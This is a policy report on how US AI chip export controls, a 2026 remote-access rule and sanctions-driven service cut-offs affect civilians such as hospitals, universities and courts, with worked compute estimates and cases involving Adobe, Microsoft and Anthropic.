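**AI models in hospitals.** Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. Suppose a program analyzes a chest X-ray in two seconds on an H200 and takes six times as long on an H20. A single H20 could still process a hospital's 1,000 daily X-rays in 3 hours and 20 minutes, compared with 33 minutes on an H200. But if the hospital trained its own model, ten days of training on H200s would become 60 days on the same number of H20s. The controls are therefore more likely to delay new medical tools than to stop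 hospitals from using existing ones.

Universities that train large models have more to lose. A university without its own H200s could try to rent some from a Chinese company, but the American licences forbid unauthorised remote use. A research group could instead use slower chips, choose a smaller model, or work on a question that needs less computing. The last is the hardest to detect because nobody records the experiments that researchers never tried.

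A shortage of chips could eliminate jobs at Chinese AI companies and data centres, but it also creates work at the Chinese firms that make substitutes. Either effect is probably small compared with the layoffs an embargo can cause, since China's factories can still sell their goods abroad. The embargo on Iraq cut off nearly all its legal export earnings, whereas the chip controls mainly restrict what China can buy.

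The tariff alone would barely affect a hospital's costs. If an H200 is worth $30,000, a 25% tariff adds $7,500. Spread over five years of constant use, that is about 17 cents an hour, or ten cents a day for the hospital that reads 1,000 X-rays. Scarcity could raise prices much more, because companies that need chips urgently will outbid others. But the Chinese company DeepSeek released a high-performing model at a far lower price than its American competitors, so expensive chips have not always made AI expensive for users.

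These are inferences about how the controls work rather than measurements of what happened to people. Tang and Tran, like Chatham House, judge the controls by chips, models and enforcement, and the House committee counts chips. None of them measures care, research output, employment or household prices, so they cannot show that civilians were unharmed. That would require a study that looked for harm with a method able to detect it.

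One such study could compare what Chinese research groups published after October 2022, depending on whether they had relied on large computers before then. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two months after the first country-wide controls, and demand for AI chips then rose everywhere. A laboratory in Wuhan that could not get chips in 2023 might have had trouble even without the controls, so the study would also need to compare Chinese laboratories with similar ones in countries that the United States had not restricted.

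### How Chinese companies get around the shortage

Chinese companies have at least five ways to make up for chips they cannot buy freely, and each has drawbacks. One is to **stockpile** chips while sales are still legal. The chips Nvidia designed to fall below the 2022 limits gave them about a year to do this. Chips already in a data centre keep working when the rules change, but a stockpile ties up money and falls further behind the newest hardware each year.

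They can also use **Chinese chips**, such as Huawei's Ascend series. Tang and Tran judge that the H200 has better software, works better in large numbers, and performs better for the same amount of electricity. A company that switches therefore has to pay engineers to adapt its programs, as India did with PARAM, and may pay more for power. The supply of Chinese chips is also limited. The January rule could have let China buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Even so, Chinese chips dominated the home market by August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

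Some chips that licences do not allow reach China through smuggling. Chatham House describes the smuggling as reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets. Buyers must pay intermediaries and may have no support when a chip fails. Nobody can measure this trade reliably, so estimates of how much computing power China lacks are also uncertain.

Developers can also get more out of the chips they have. DeepSeek did so by managing memory better and training partly on synthetic (computer-generated) data. Its models are **open-weight**, so anyone can download and run them. This matters for civilians because a hospital can use a model without owning any of the chips that trained it. But efficiency has not removed the need for good hardware, and Hmaidi and Chang point out that DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia's chips. An American company with more chips can also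 copy published methods and gain from them.

The last option is to **rent computing power abroad**. Companies in Singapore and several other countries could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers, until a November 2026 rule restricted this. The trade may have been much larger than direct sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in sales the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, or less than $10 billion a year at that rate. This comparison is rough because the forecast may include chips that also served other customers, and Nvidia expected to sell the chips elsewhere.

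Renting computing power abroad suits an AI company better than a hospital, because the company can train a model on public text in Malaysia, but the hospital may not be allowed to send patient records there.

China can do all this because it has its own chip factories, many engineers and very large companies. As with scanner parts for Russia, the fixed costs of a substitute matter less in a large market. A small country's only AI company would have to spread the cost of adapting its programs over few chips, and would probably have no domestic chip to switch to. Open-weight models are the main exception, since a poor country can download them as easily as China can. The absence of visible harm in China would therefore be weak evidence of what the same controls would do to a smaller economy.

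### Rare earths and MRI scans

The chip controls could also hurt civilians outside China through Chinese retaliation. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to the widening American chip curbs, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It suspended the ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Manufacturers use these minerals in products ranging from chips to satellites and military equipment.

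The minerals with the clearest medical uses came under control later. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and medicine. The seven include gadolinium, which makes abnormalities show up more clearly on some MRI scans, and lutetium and yttrium, which are used in radioactive drugs. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that this step came after Trump announced worldwide tariffs. Any harm from a gadolinium shortage would therefore stem mainly from the tariff dispute, and it would be wrong to attribute all of it to the chip controls.

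The new rules also affected buyers outside the United States. Taylor Wessing's *China's rare earth export controls* (2025) reports that the rules surprised many European life-science companies, and that China has nearly 90% of the world's rare-earth refining capacity. China widened its controls in October 2025 and paused the additions until 10 January 2027, but the April licensing requirement appears to have stayed in force. In November 2026 rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026).

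Doctors and hospitals had good reason to worry about the supply of gadolinium contrast. Thomas Grist, a radiologist quoted in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Thomas Grist discusses impact of rare earths restrictions in The Washington Post*, said that it has no direct alternative. The American Hospital Association warned the government about dependence on China for it. Grist and the association were warning about what might happen and did not report patients going without it. Bayer, which makes gadolinium contrast, told AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, that it had a robust global supply network and was monitoring the situation.

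A gadolinium shortage is easier to avoid because each scan uses so little of the metal. A standard dose for a 70-kilogram adult contains about 1.1 grams, so one tonne is enough for roughly 900,000 scans, before manufacturing losses. A drug company could store a long supply in a small warehouse and pay several times the usual price without adding much to the cost of a scan. The stockpile would help only until it ran out, because new suppliers would need to separate the gadolinium from other minerals and purify it with repeated acid washes, as *Gadolinium Pollution* describes.

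A severe shortage would probably have been noticed. In 2022 a Covid lockdown closed a Shanghai factory that made iodine contrast, which hospitals use for CT scans. American hospitals soon had to ration it and postpone less urgent scans, according to Radiology Business' *The impact of Trump tariffs on iodine contrast media costs*. The licensing rules slow the supply of a raw material rather than stopping a finished product, so any effect on patients would come later and could be much milder, and a few weeks' delay at one hospital could easily go unreported.

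### Are the controls humane because they are narrow?

There is a fairly strong case that the controls are more humane than a broad embargo. China can still import food, medicine and medical scanners, earn money from exports, and make most payments through ordinary banks. It therefore mostly avoids the disruptions to trade and payments that did the most visible damage in Iraq and Iran. China can also replace part of what it loses under the controls.

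The case against the controls is that AI chips have many uses, and a limit on computing power restricts harmless uses along with harmful ones. The same H200s could help design a weapon or a drug. Tang and Tran note that the United States has never settled whether it wants to cap China's AI capability, slow its progress or only shape the conditions under which it develops. If the aim is to slow AI in general, some delay to civilian research is part of how the policy works, not an accident of enforcement.

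How much chip controls harm civilians depends largely on whether military uses and the most advanced models need far more computing power than ordinary civilian uses do. The 1995 Stanford study of supercomputer controls addressed the same question and found only a narrow range of sensible thresholds. Chatham House argues that smaller models for specific tasks are becoming more valuable, and that countries gain from AI largely by using it widely. If so, Chinese hospitals and factories can get much of the benefit with chips they already have. But Chatham House uses this point to argue that chip controls will not hold China back for long. Supporters who say the controls greatly slow Chinese AI have a harder time showing that civilians lose almost nothing.

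The loss would also depend on what was already holding civilian AI back. Suppose the controls delay a diagnostic tool by one year, and the tool would prevent 1,000 deaths a year. If hospitals were ready to use it at once, the delay would lead to about 1,000 more deaths. If they needed that year anyway to train staff and get the tool approved, it might lead to none.

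## The AI Diffusion Rule and the 2026 remote-access rule compared

American controls kept Chinese companies from freely buying the fastest chips, but did not clearly stop them from renting the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued two rules to control what happens to chips in other countries. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited chip sales to most of the world, but the government dropped it before companies had to comply. The remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts large amounts of computing for customers from 22 countries and Macau, wherever the data centre is.

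Both rules measure computing power in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but those are half as long, so its TPP is the same. TPP doesn't include memory, so the H200, an H100 with more memory, has no higher a TPP.

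### Three tiers of countries

BIS published the Diffusion Rule five days before President Trump took office. The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), tightened controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced AI models. The control on weights covered only closed models, so a hospital could still have downloaded an open-weight one. For chips, the rule required a licence for exports to every country, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's location, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

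The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy chips under a broad exception. Hogan Lovells explains that for some transactions, the buyer had to promise not to pass the chips on to countries outside the tier or rent out access to them there. If the chips totaled more than 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the promise before the first shipment. The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, where the existing restrictions stayed in place.

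The middle tier covered the remaining countries, about 150 of them, ranging from Switzerland to India and Kenya. The Biden administration described the limit for each country as roughly 50,000 advanced chips over 2025–27, or about 790 million TPP. It also said that orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips, or about 27 million TPP, would need no licence and would not count towards the country's limit. That figure is consistent with WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which describes the small-order exception as more than twice the size of the 2026 threshold. Larger data centre companies could apply for an approved status that let them import more if they met conditions on security and on where they put the chips.

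### Predictions about a rule that never applied

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) described this as a formal rescission, but BIS dates the formal rescission to November 2026. Some buyers may have changed their orders in the four months when they expected the rule to apply. Apart from that, there are only predictions of what the rule would have done.

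The Trump administration said it dropped the rule because the rule stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged American diplomacy. Chip companies and some allied governments had also protested. Industry critics warned that middle-tier countries would buy Chinese chips instead. These critics had sales to lose, and China could not have replaced those sales quickly, because its own companies wanted the limited supply of Chinese chips. The warning is more plausible for the 2030s than for the three years the limits covered.

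Most of the rule's defenders were the people who wrote it. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) presented it as both advancing innovation and protecting national security. The administration also argued that most chip orders, especially those from universities and medical institutions, were small enough for the exception. That was probably true by number of orders, but a few very large buyers account for much of the computing power.

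The defenders seem to have been right about direct purchases by buyers in the poorest countries. A Kenyan hospital network that wanted 100 H100s would have used about 6% of the small-order exception. The country limit would have mattered more where companies planned large data centres. It was the same for every country regardless of population, so India's 50,000 chips would have come to one for every 28,000 people, while a country of five million would have had one for every 100.

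A hospital in a large middle-income country could still have faced higher costs. Suppose India's companies reached the limit in 2026 and the price of renting a chip in India doubled. A company training a chatbot could rent in Japan instead. A hospital that may not send patient records abroad would have to pay the higher price, or import its own chips under the exception and hire people to run them. A poor country that rents from a bigger neighbour could also have faced higher prices, even if it was far below its own limit. Approved data centres might have prevented such a shortage, so even the direction of the effect on prices is uncertain.

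### What 12 million TPP can do

The remote-access rule is based on the data centre's customers rather than the country where the chips go. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. "Knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

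Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a similar figure of 750 from the news site TechCrunch. At full speed an H100 does about 10^15 operations per second, and 40% of that is a reasonable rate for training a large model. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is

760 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 operations

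By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter (a learned number) for each word fragment the model reads. On that basis, 760 chips could train a model with 70 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion word fragments in three months. This would cost about $4 million if each chip rents for $2.50 an hour. The same chips would need about ten years to train a model that takes 10^26 operations, a threshold some laws use to define the most advanced models.

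Most medical and scientific uses would fit below the threshold. If an H200 can analyze a chest X-ray in two seconds, 760 of them could analyze about 33 million a day. A hospital that trains its own scan-reading model on 64 H100s would use 8% of the allowance. A university could adapt an existing language model to a local language, and a weather service could run an AI forecasting model, well within the allowance.

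A popular service in a large country might exceed the threshold. Suppose a health chatbot uses ten seconds of one chip's time for each answer. The 760 chips could then give about 6.6 million answers a day, which is enough for Haiti but perhaps not for a country of 100 million people who use it often. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". That is true for a commercial AI company, but almost any hospital would stay well below it with today's methods. Civilian needs may grow, though, and the limit will protect fewer users if BIS leaves it unchanged, as happened when desktop computers overtook the 1996 supercomputer threshold.

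### Whose use counts

The threshold protects small users only if BIS counts each customer separately, and lawyers describe the count differently. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing provided to "a" company from a restricted country, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) also uses the singular. WilmerHale says BIS counts the access that all such companies receive at a data centre.

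The difference could decide whether a small customer gets served. Suppose a data centre in South Africa rents 100 H100s to each of ten companies from the Democratic Republic of Congo. Each company uses about 1.6 million TPP, far below the limit, but together they exceed it with 15.8 million. Or suppose a Chinese company already rents 755 chips there and a Haitian medical laboratory asks for eight. If BIS adds the two customers' chips together, the laboratory's request takes the total over the limit. The operator could apply for a licence, but it would be cheaper to turn the laboratory away.

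The rule also counts "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as one system, together, so two sites with 400 H100s each could exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the computing they sell to restricted customers from the rest.

Staying below 12 million TPP is not always enough either. WilmerHale notes that an older requirement already applies when a restricted company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A centre with 16 advanced chips could fall under this requirement if a Haitian company used nine of them.

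It is unclear whether the rule covers public hospitals and universities. Most of the law firms describe it as applying to "companies", which would not naturally include a state hospital. Jones Day writes "entities", and includes those merely located in a restricted country. The wording also matters for aid organisations. A test based on location would cover a Geneva-based medical charity with a clinic in Port-au-Prince, while one based on headquarters would not. BIS could clarify this in one sentence. Until it does, a cautious operator has reason to use the wider reading.

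China was the main reason for the rule, but the list of restricted countries includes some of the world's poorest. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries. They include Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, Eritrea and Haiti, which are listed because of arms embargoes, not because they train powerful AI models. Katten also names Cambodia, but BIS (2026) had removed it from the list in February.

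The rule may also affect companies in these countries that rent no chips themselves. It covers customers who use a data centre to train AI models for a restricted company or to supply models to one. If a French developer used 1,000 H100s in Norway to build a tuberculosis-screening model for a Congolese company, the data centre would probably need a licence. It is harder to tell how BIS would treat a general chatbot that runs on 50,000 chips and has a few hundred business customers in Congo. If BIS counts only those customers' share of the computing, that share is far below the limit. If it counts the whole system, the chatbot's owner might find it simpler to block the country.

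### An exception for shopping recommendations

The law firms describe one exception to the data-centre control based on what the computing is for. It covers "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as the videos in a social media feed. The system must do nothing else, and it may not generate new content. A data centre can run one for a Chinese company with any number of chips, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

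None of the firms mentions an exemption for health or humanitarian work. An online shop from a restricted country could therefore use 5,000 H100s to recommend products without a licence, while a drug company from the same country would need one to use 1,000 for vaccine research. The shop could not lend its chips to the drug company at night, because the system would no longer be used only for recommendations.

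One security argument for this choice is that a recommender is harder to turn to military use than a computer for drug research. But BIS could have allowed some larger medical projects under supervision, as IBM's employee supervised the Chinese weather service's computers. BIS can still grant licences in individual cases. The loss is likely to be small at first because few medical projects need more than 760 H100s. An exemption would help mainly if BIS counts customers together.

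### How far each rule follows a chip

The remote-access rule covers fewer customers than the Diffusion Rule would have, but it regulates more of what happens to the chips after their sale. If a data centre in Thailand bought its chips for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. The operator is responsible even if someone else imported the chips.

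Unlike many American rules, this one counts even a small amount of American content in a foreign product, so a restricted chip is still covered when a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server. Suppliers must also find out who owns a data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not tell them, BIS presumes that the suppliers know of a violation.

These checks are another fixed cost, which is hardest to recover from small customers. If a data centre must spend $5,000 tracing the owners of a foreign clinic that would pay $3,000 a year for computing, it loses money on the clinic in the first year even if the clinic passes.

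### Five countries where small orders need a licence

For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the rule also requires a licence for the chips themselves, whatever their intended use. About 600 million people live in these countries. BIS says chips sent there are at high risk of reaching prohibited users. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how the four Asian countries rose quickly among the top importers of advanced chips after the United States restricted sales to China. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

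Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. But the new rule removed the Diffusion Rule's small-order exception, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The 2026 rule is therefore stricter than the one it replaced for a small buyer in one of the five countries. The table applies both rules as written to four hypothetical customers.

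| Customer | AI Diffusion Rule | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian hospital buying 8 H100s | No licence, as a small order | Licence needed |
| American cloud company installing 5,000 H100s in Brazil | Licence or approved status needed | No licence, if its supplier reports monthly |
| Indian company installing 60,000 H100s in India | Over the country limit without approved status | No licence, unless it serves restricted customers above the threshold |
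| Haitian company renting 8 H100s abroad | Unclear | No licence, if BIS counts it separately and it is not the main user |

The Brazilian hospital can still get computing by renting from an American company's data centre in São Paulo, which may be cheaper than owning chips. But it would then depend on a foreign supplier that can close its account, and a Brazilian cloud company would lose a customer to a competitor that needs no licence.

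The rule restores older licence requirements, which had covered most of the Middle East, for two further groups of countries. Exports to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, unless the United States has already approved the buyer. BIS's *News and Updates* reports that in July 2026 the Commerce Department cleared the Emirati government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence, in line with an agreement that also included Emirati investment in American data centres. Governments without money to invest, such as Haiti's, cannot negotiate such terms.

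### Ninety days and a dispute over authority

Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, though WilmerHale thinks BIS means the 12 million threshold. An operator whose application is still pending at the deadline may have to choose between dropping these customers and risking its supply of chips. Customers with one large job could finish it by then, but a service that people use every day would have to move.

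BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. It used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. Opponents can argue that BIS would not have needed the bill if it already had the power.

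BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It argues that it regulates both the chips and their use, and that a change of use counts as a transfer. This argument is fairly convincing for a new shipment, since export rules have long depended on what a buyer will do with the goods. It is weaker for chips that have been in Thailand for two years, when the only change is who rents them.

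BIS also says that some past rentals were already illegal under an October 2023 rule. The rule banned exports of advanced chips "for an entity" based in China but did not specify whether renting out their use counted. BIS now says that it did, at least where a Chinese company was the main user, and that companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable. In May 2026, BIS (2026) had told data centre operators acting in good faith that its guidance did not require them to stop using chips they already had, "until further notice".

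BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the 90 days run out, and could still change the threshold or add an exemption. Meanwhile, enforcement in the region has continued through the Entity List. PRIA's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025), a regularly updated page on American regulation, lists seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that were added on 23 November, four days after the remote-access rule took effect.

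## Suppliers that cut off cloud and software services

Because checking customers is costly or slow, some suppliers have cut off far more of them than a restriction covered.

### Adobe in Venezuela

On 5 August 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13884, which blocked the property of Venezuela's government. Two months later Adobe, the American maker of Photoshop, announced that it would close every account in the country to comply, including free ones. The Hacker News' *I have really bad news for Adobe customers in Venezuela…* (2019) estimated that this affected thousands of users and companies. They had three weeks, until 28 October, to download their files.

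Adobe interpreted the order as prohibiting almost all dealings between American companies and people in Venezuela. Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order* (2019) pointed out that the order covered the government's property, not business with private citizens. Adobe may have had no easy way to tell a freelance designer from one who worked for a ministry. However, it was probably overcomplying, since other large technology companies had not made similar moves, according to The Next Web's *Adobe cancels all Venezuelan accounts, highlighting problems with subscription apps* (2019).

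Adobe also changed its interpretation of the order. It first told customers that it could not legally give refunds. PetaPixel (2019) reported that by 9 October Adobe was promising refunds to everyone who had bought directly from it, and had decided to keep Behance, its site for displaying creative work, open to Venezuelans. Adobe reportedly obtained an American licence just before the deadline and kept the other accounts open too. If so, customers lost mainly the time and money they had spent preparing to leave.

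### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner 49.13% owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then suspended its services to the company, and employees lost their Outlook email and Teams accounts. ThePrint dates the suspension to 28 July, but the Delhi High Court was already acting on Nayara's lawsuit that day, so the suspension may have happened slightly earlier.

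The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports Nayara's complaint that Microsoft was also restricting access to the refiner's own data and to tools it had fully paid for. Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian provider, for temporary email. It argued that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. EU sanctions generally bind European companies and business done in Europe, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's Indian subsidiary had to obey them. But Microsoft has a large European business to protect and may have depended on its European operations to serve Nayara.

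Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, before the court could hear the case. The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped. Microsoft said it was discussing "service continuity" for Nayara with the EU, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). The judge didn't rule on whether Microsoft had been entitled to cut off the services, although ThePrint describes the case as ending in Nayara's favour. *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services* (Yadav, 2025) reports that the judge let Nayara withdraw its lawsuit and return to court if the problem recurred.

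### The prosecutor's email

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people accused of war crimes and other atrocities. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. About 14 weeks later, the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). Microsoft did not respond to a request for comment.

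Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has since given a different account, saying that the company neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Techzine reports that Microsoft was in contact with the court when Khan's account was disconnected. A Microsoft director later told British members of parliament that the court, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn off the email. But Microsoft then asked Parliament to change the record of this evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

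Smith's denial and the Associated Press report can both be true, because Microsoft could have kept serving the court while one account was closed. It remains unclear who closed it. The sanctions barred American companies from serving Khan without a licence, so even if the court made the decision, it may have felt it had little choice.

Sanctioned judges have lost many more services. In Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost describes losing credit cards issued in Canada and the Netherlands, along with services from Amazon and Google. The French judge Nicolas Guillou cannot order online if an American intermediary is involved.

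### An order about foreigners that cut off everyone

On 12 June 2026, the American AI developer Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign staff, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Americans therefore lost access too, although the order did not restrict them.

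Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. The order treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to Commerce's earlier advice. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. On 26 June Commerce exempted selected partners from the restriction on Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Access returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

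Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". But Fable had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working, so few customers could have come to depend on it. The same order could do much more harm if it cut off a service that clinics had built into their daily work.

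### Why a service stops before a chip does

A hosted AI model runs on the supplier's computers, which check the customer's account before answering a request. If the supplier disables the account, the next request fails. A customer who owns chips can normally run them without anyone's permission. The table shows what typically happens when a supplier stops dealing with a customer.

| What the customer uses | Does it keep working? | Stored data | Updates and support |
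|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in its own building | Yes, until they fail | Stays with the customer | End |
| Installed program with a permanent licence | Yes | Stays with the customer | End |
| Subscription program that checks the account online | Only for a short grace period | Local files stay, online files may be locked | End |
| Cloud account or hosted AI model | No | Locked unless the supplier allows a download | End |

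Adobe's programs belong in the third row. They contact Adobe's servers each time they start, and if they can't connect, they usually keep working for 14 days, according to TechPowerUp.

Suppose one university owns 64 AI chips and another rents 64. If 5% of the first university's chips fail each year and it cannot replace them, it still has about 55 after three years. The second university could lose access to all 64 at once if its provider cut it off. But it can also recover faster if another provider accepts it, as Nayara did with its email, whereas a buyer who needs new chips may wait months for a shipment.

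Moving the data can take longer than finding a new provider. A hospital with 100 terabytes of scans in the cloud would need more than nine days to download them over a one-gigabit-per-second line, even at full speed. The three weeks that Adobe offered would be enough if the hospital had somewhere to store the scans. If it lost access without notice, as Nayara did, it would have to rely on copies it already had. It might also need new software to open the files.

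### Limits by country and by owner

AI developers also refuse customers without being ordered to. Anthropic publishes a list of supported countries and prohibits use of its services in some others, such as China, citing legal, regulatory and security risks. OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

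In September 2025 Anthropic began refusing service to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever the organisation operates. The Decoder names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the firms the rule could affect. Anthropic explains in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese companies had been getting access through subsidiaries abroad, and that Chinese law can compel them to share data or help intelligence services.

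Anthropic's ownership rule covers many companies that American sanctions do not. The sanctions block a company if sanctioned parties together own 50% or more of it. If a Chinese hospital group that is not under sanctions owns 60% of a clinic in Kenya, an American company can legally sell the clinic accounting software. Anthropic, however, bars the clinic from using its models, for reasons apparently unrelated to anything the clinic does.

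Anthropic's motives may be partly commercial, since it also worries that Chinese companies will use its models' answers to train competing models. But TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reports that the policy could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, and that potential loss makes the security explanation more credible.

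The reason for a cut-off affects who can reverse it. Anthropic had a legal duty to exclude foreigners in June 2026, so it could not readmit them until Commerce changed the order. By contrast, it can change its own security policy at any time. Adobe and Microsoft were responding to real sanctions but seem to have had some choice about how far to go. Customers of such suppliers can ask for a clearer licence or sue, though some suppliers may still withhold service, as with blocked online services in Iran.

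### Licences and local hosting

After Khan lost his email, the ICC decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a centre backed by the German government. But local suppliers can also fear secondary sanctions. By September 2026 ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had dropped its contracts with the court, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026).

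On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. The National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* describes the licences that the United States issued the same day. One allows the court's ordinary operations to continue until 7 April 2027. Another, with no end date, covers internet services, business software, data storage, cybersecurity and related cloud services. Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University quoted by Cybernews, thinks the United States wanted to avoid giving Europeans another reason to abandon American technology.

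The cloud licence covers most of the court's staff, but not people and groups who are themselves under sanctions. An American company can therefore store the court's files but may not provide the service to a sanctioned judge who needs to read them. The licence also doesn't cover the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, which the United States sanctioned in September 2025.

The International Criminal Court plans to spend more than €1 million in 2027 on keeping its systems running and moving to services outside American jurisdiction. It has set aside another €140,000 for advice on the move, and its member states have let it draw on a €10 million contingency fund. These figures come from CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026), which cites the Russian state news agency TASS. A small hospital forced to make a similar move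 would probably have to take the money from patient care.

European governments have offered the court support, but it is less certain what they will do to help. Belgium has called for the EU to use its blocking law, which can forbid European companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions. A British minister said on 30 October that the government "strongly disagrees" with the sanctions and was still assessing what support might be appropriate for those affected, according to UK Parliament's *International Criminal Court* (2026).

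Sanctions on a hosting provider can cut off all its customers at once. In August 2026 the United States listed Autistici/Inventati, an Italian hosting collective, as a terrorist organisation, accusing it of running digital infrastructure for violent left-wing groups. The collective lost its PayPal account, its internet domain and an Italian bank account, and announced within days that it would shut down. OFAC's *Counter Terrorism Designations; Issuance of Counter Terrorism General License* (2026) announced a licence for winding down dealings with the collective. Such a licence can give customers time to leave but does not keep their service running.

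### Harm to patients and households

Reports on these incidents describe lost accounts and services, but they don't measure any effect on patients' health or household incomes. A disruption at Nayara could affect many households, because its refinery can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. Nayara did cut production that July, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, not to the loss of Microsoft's services.

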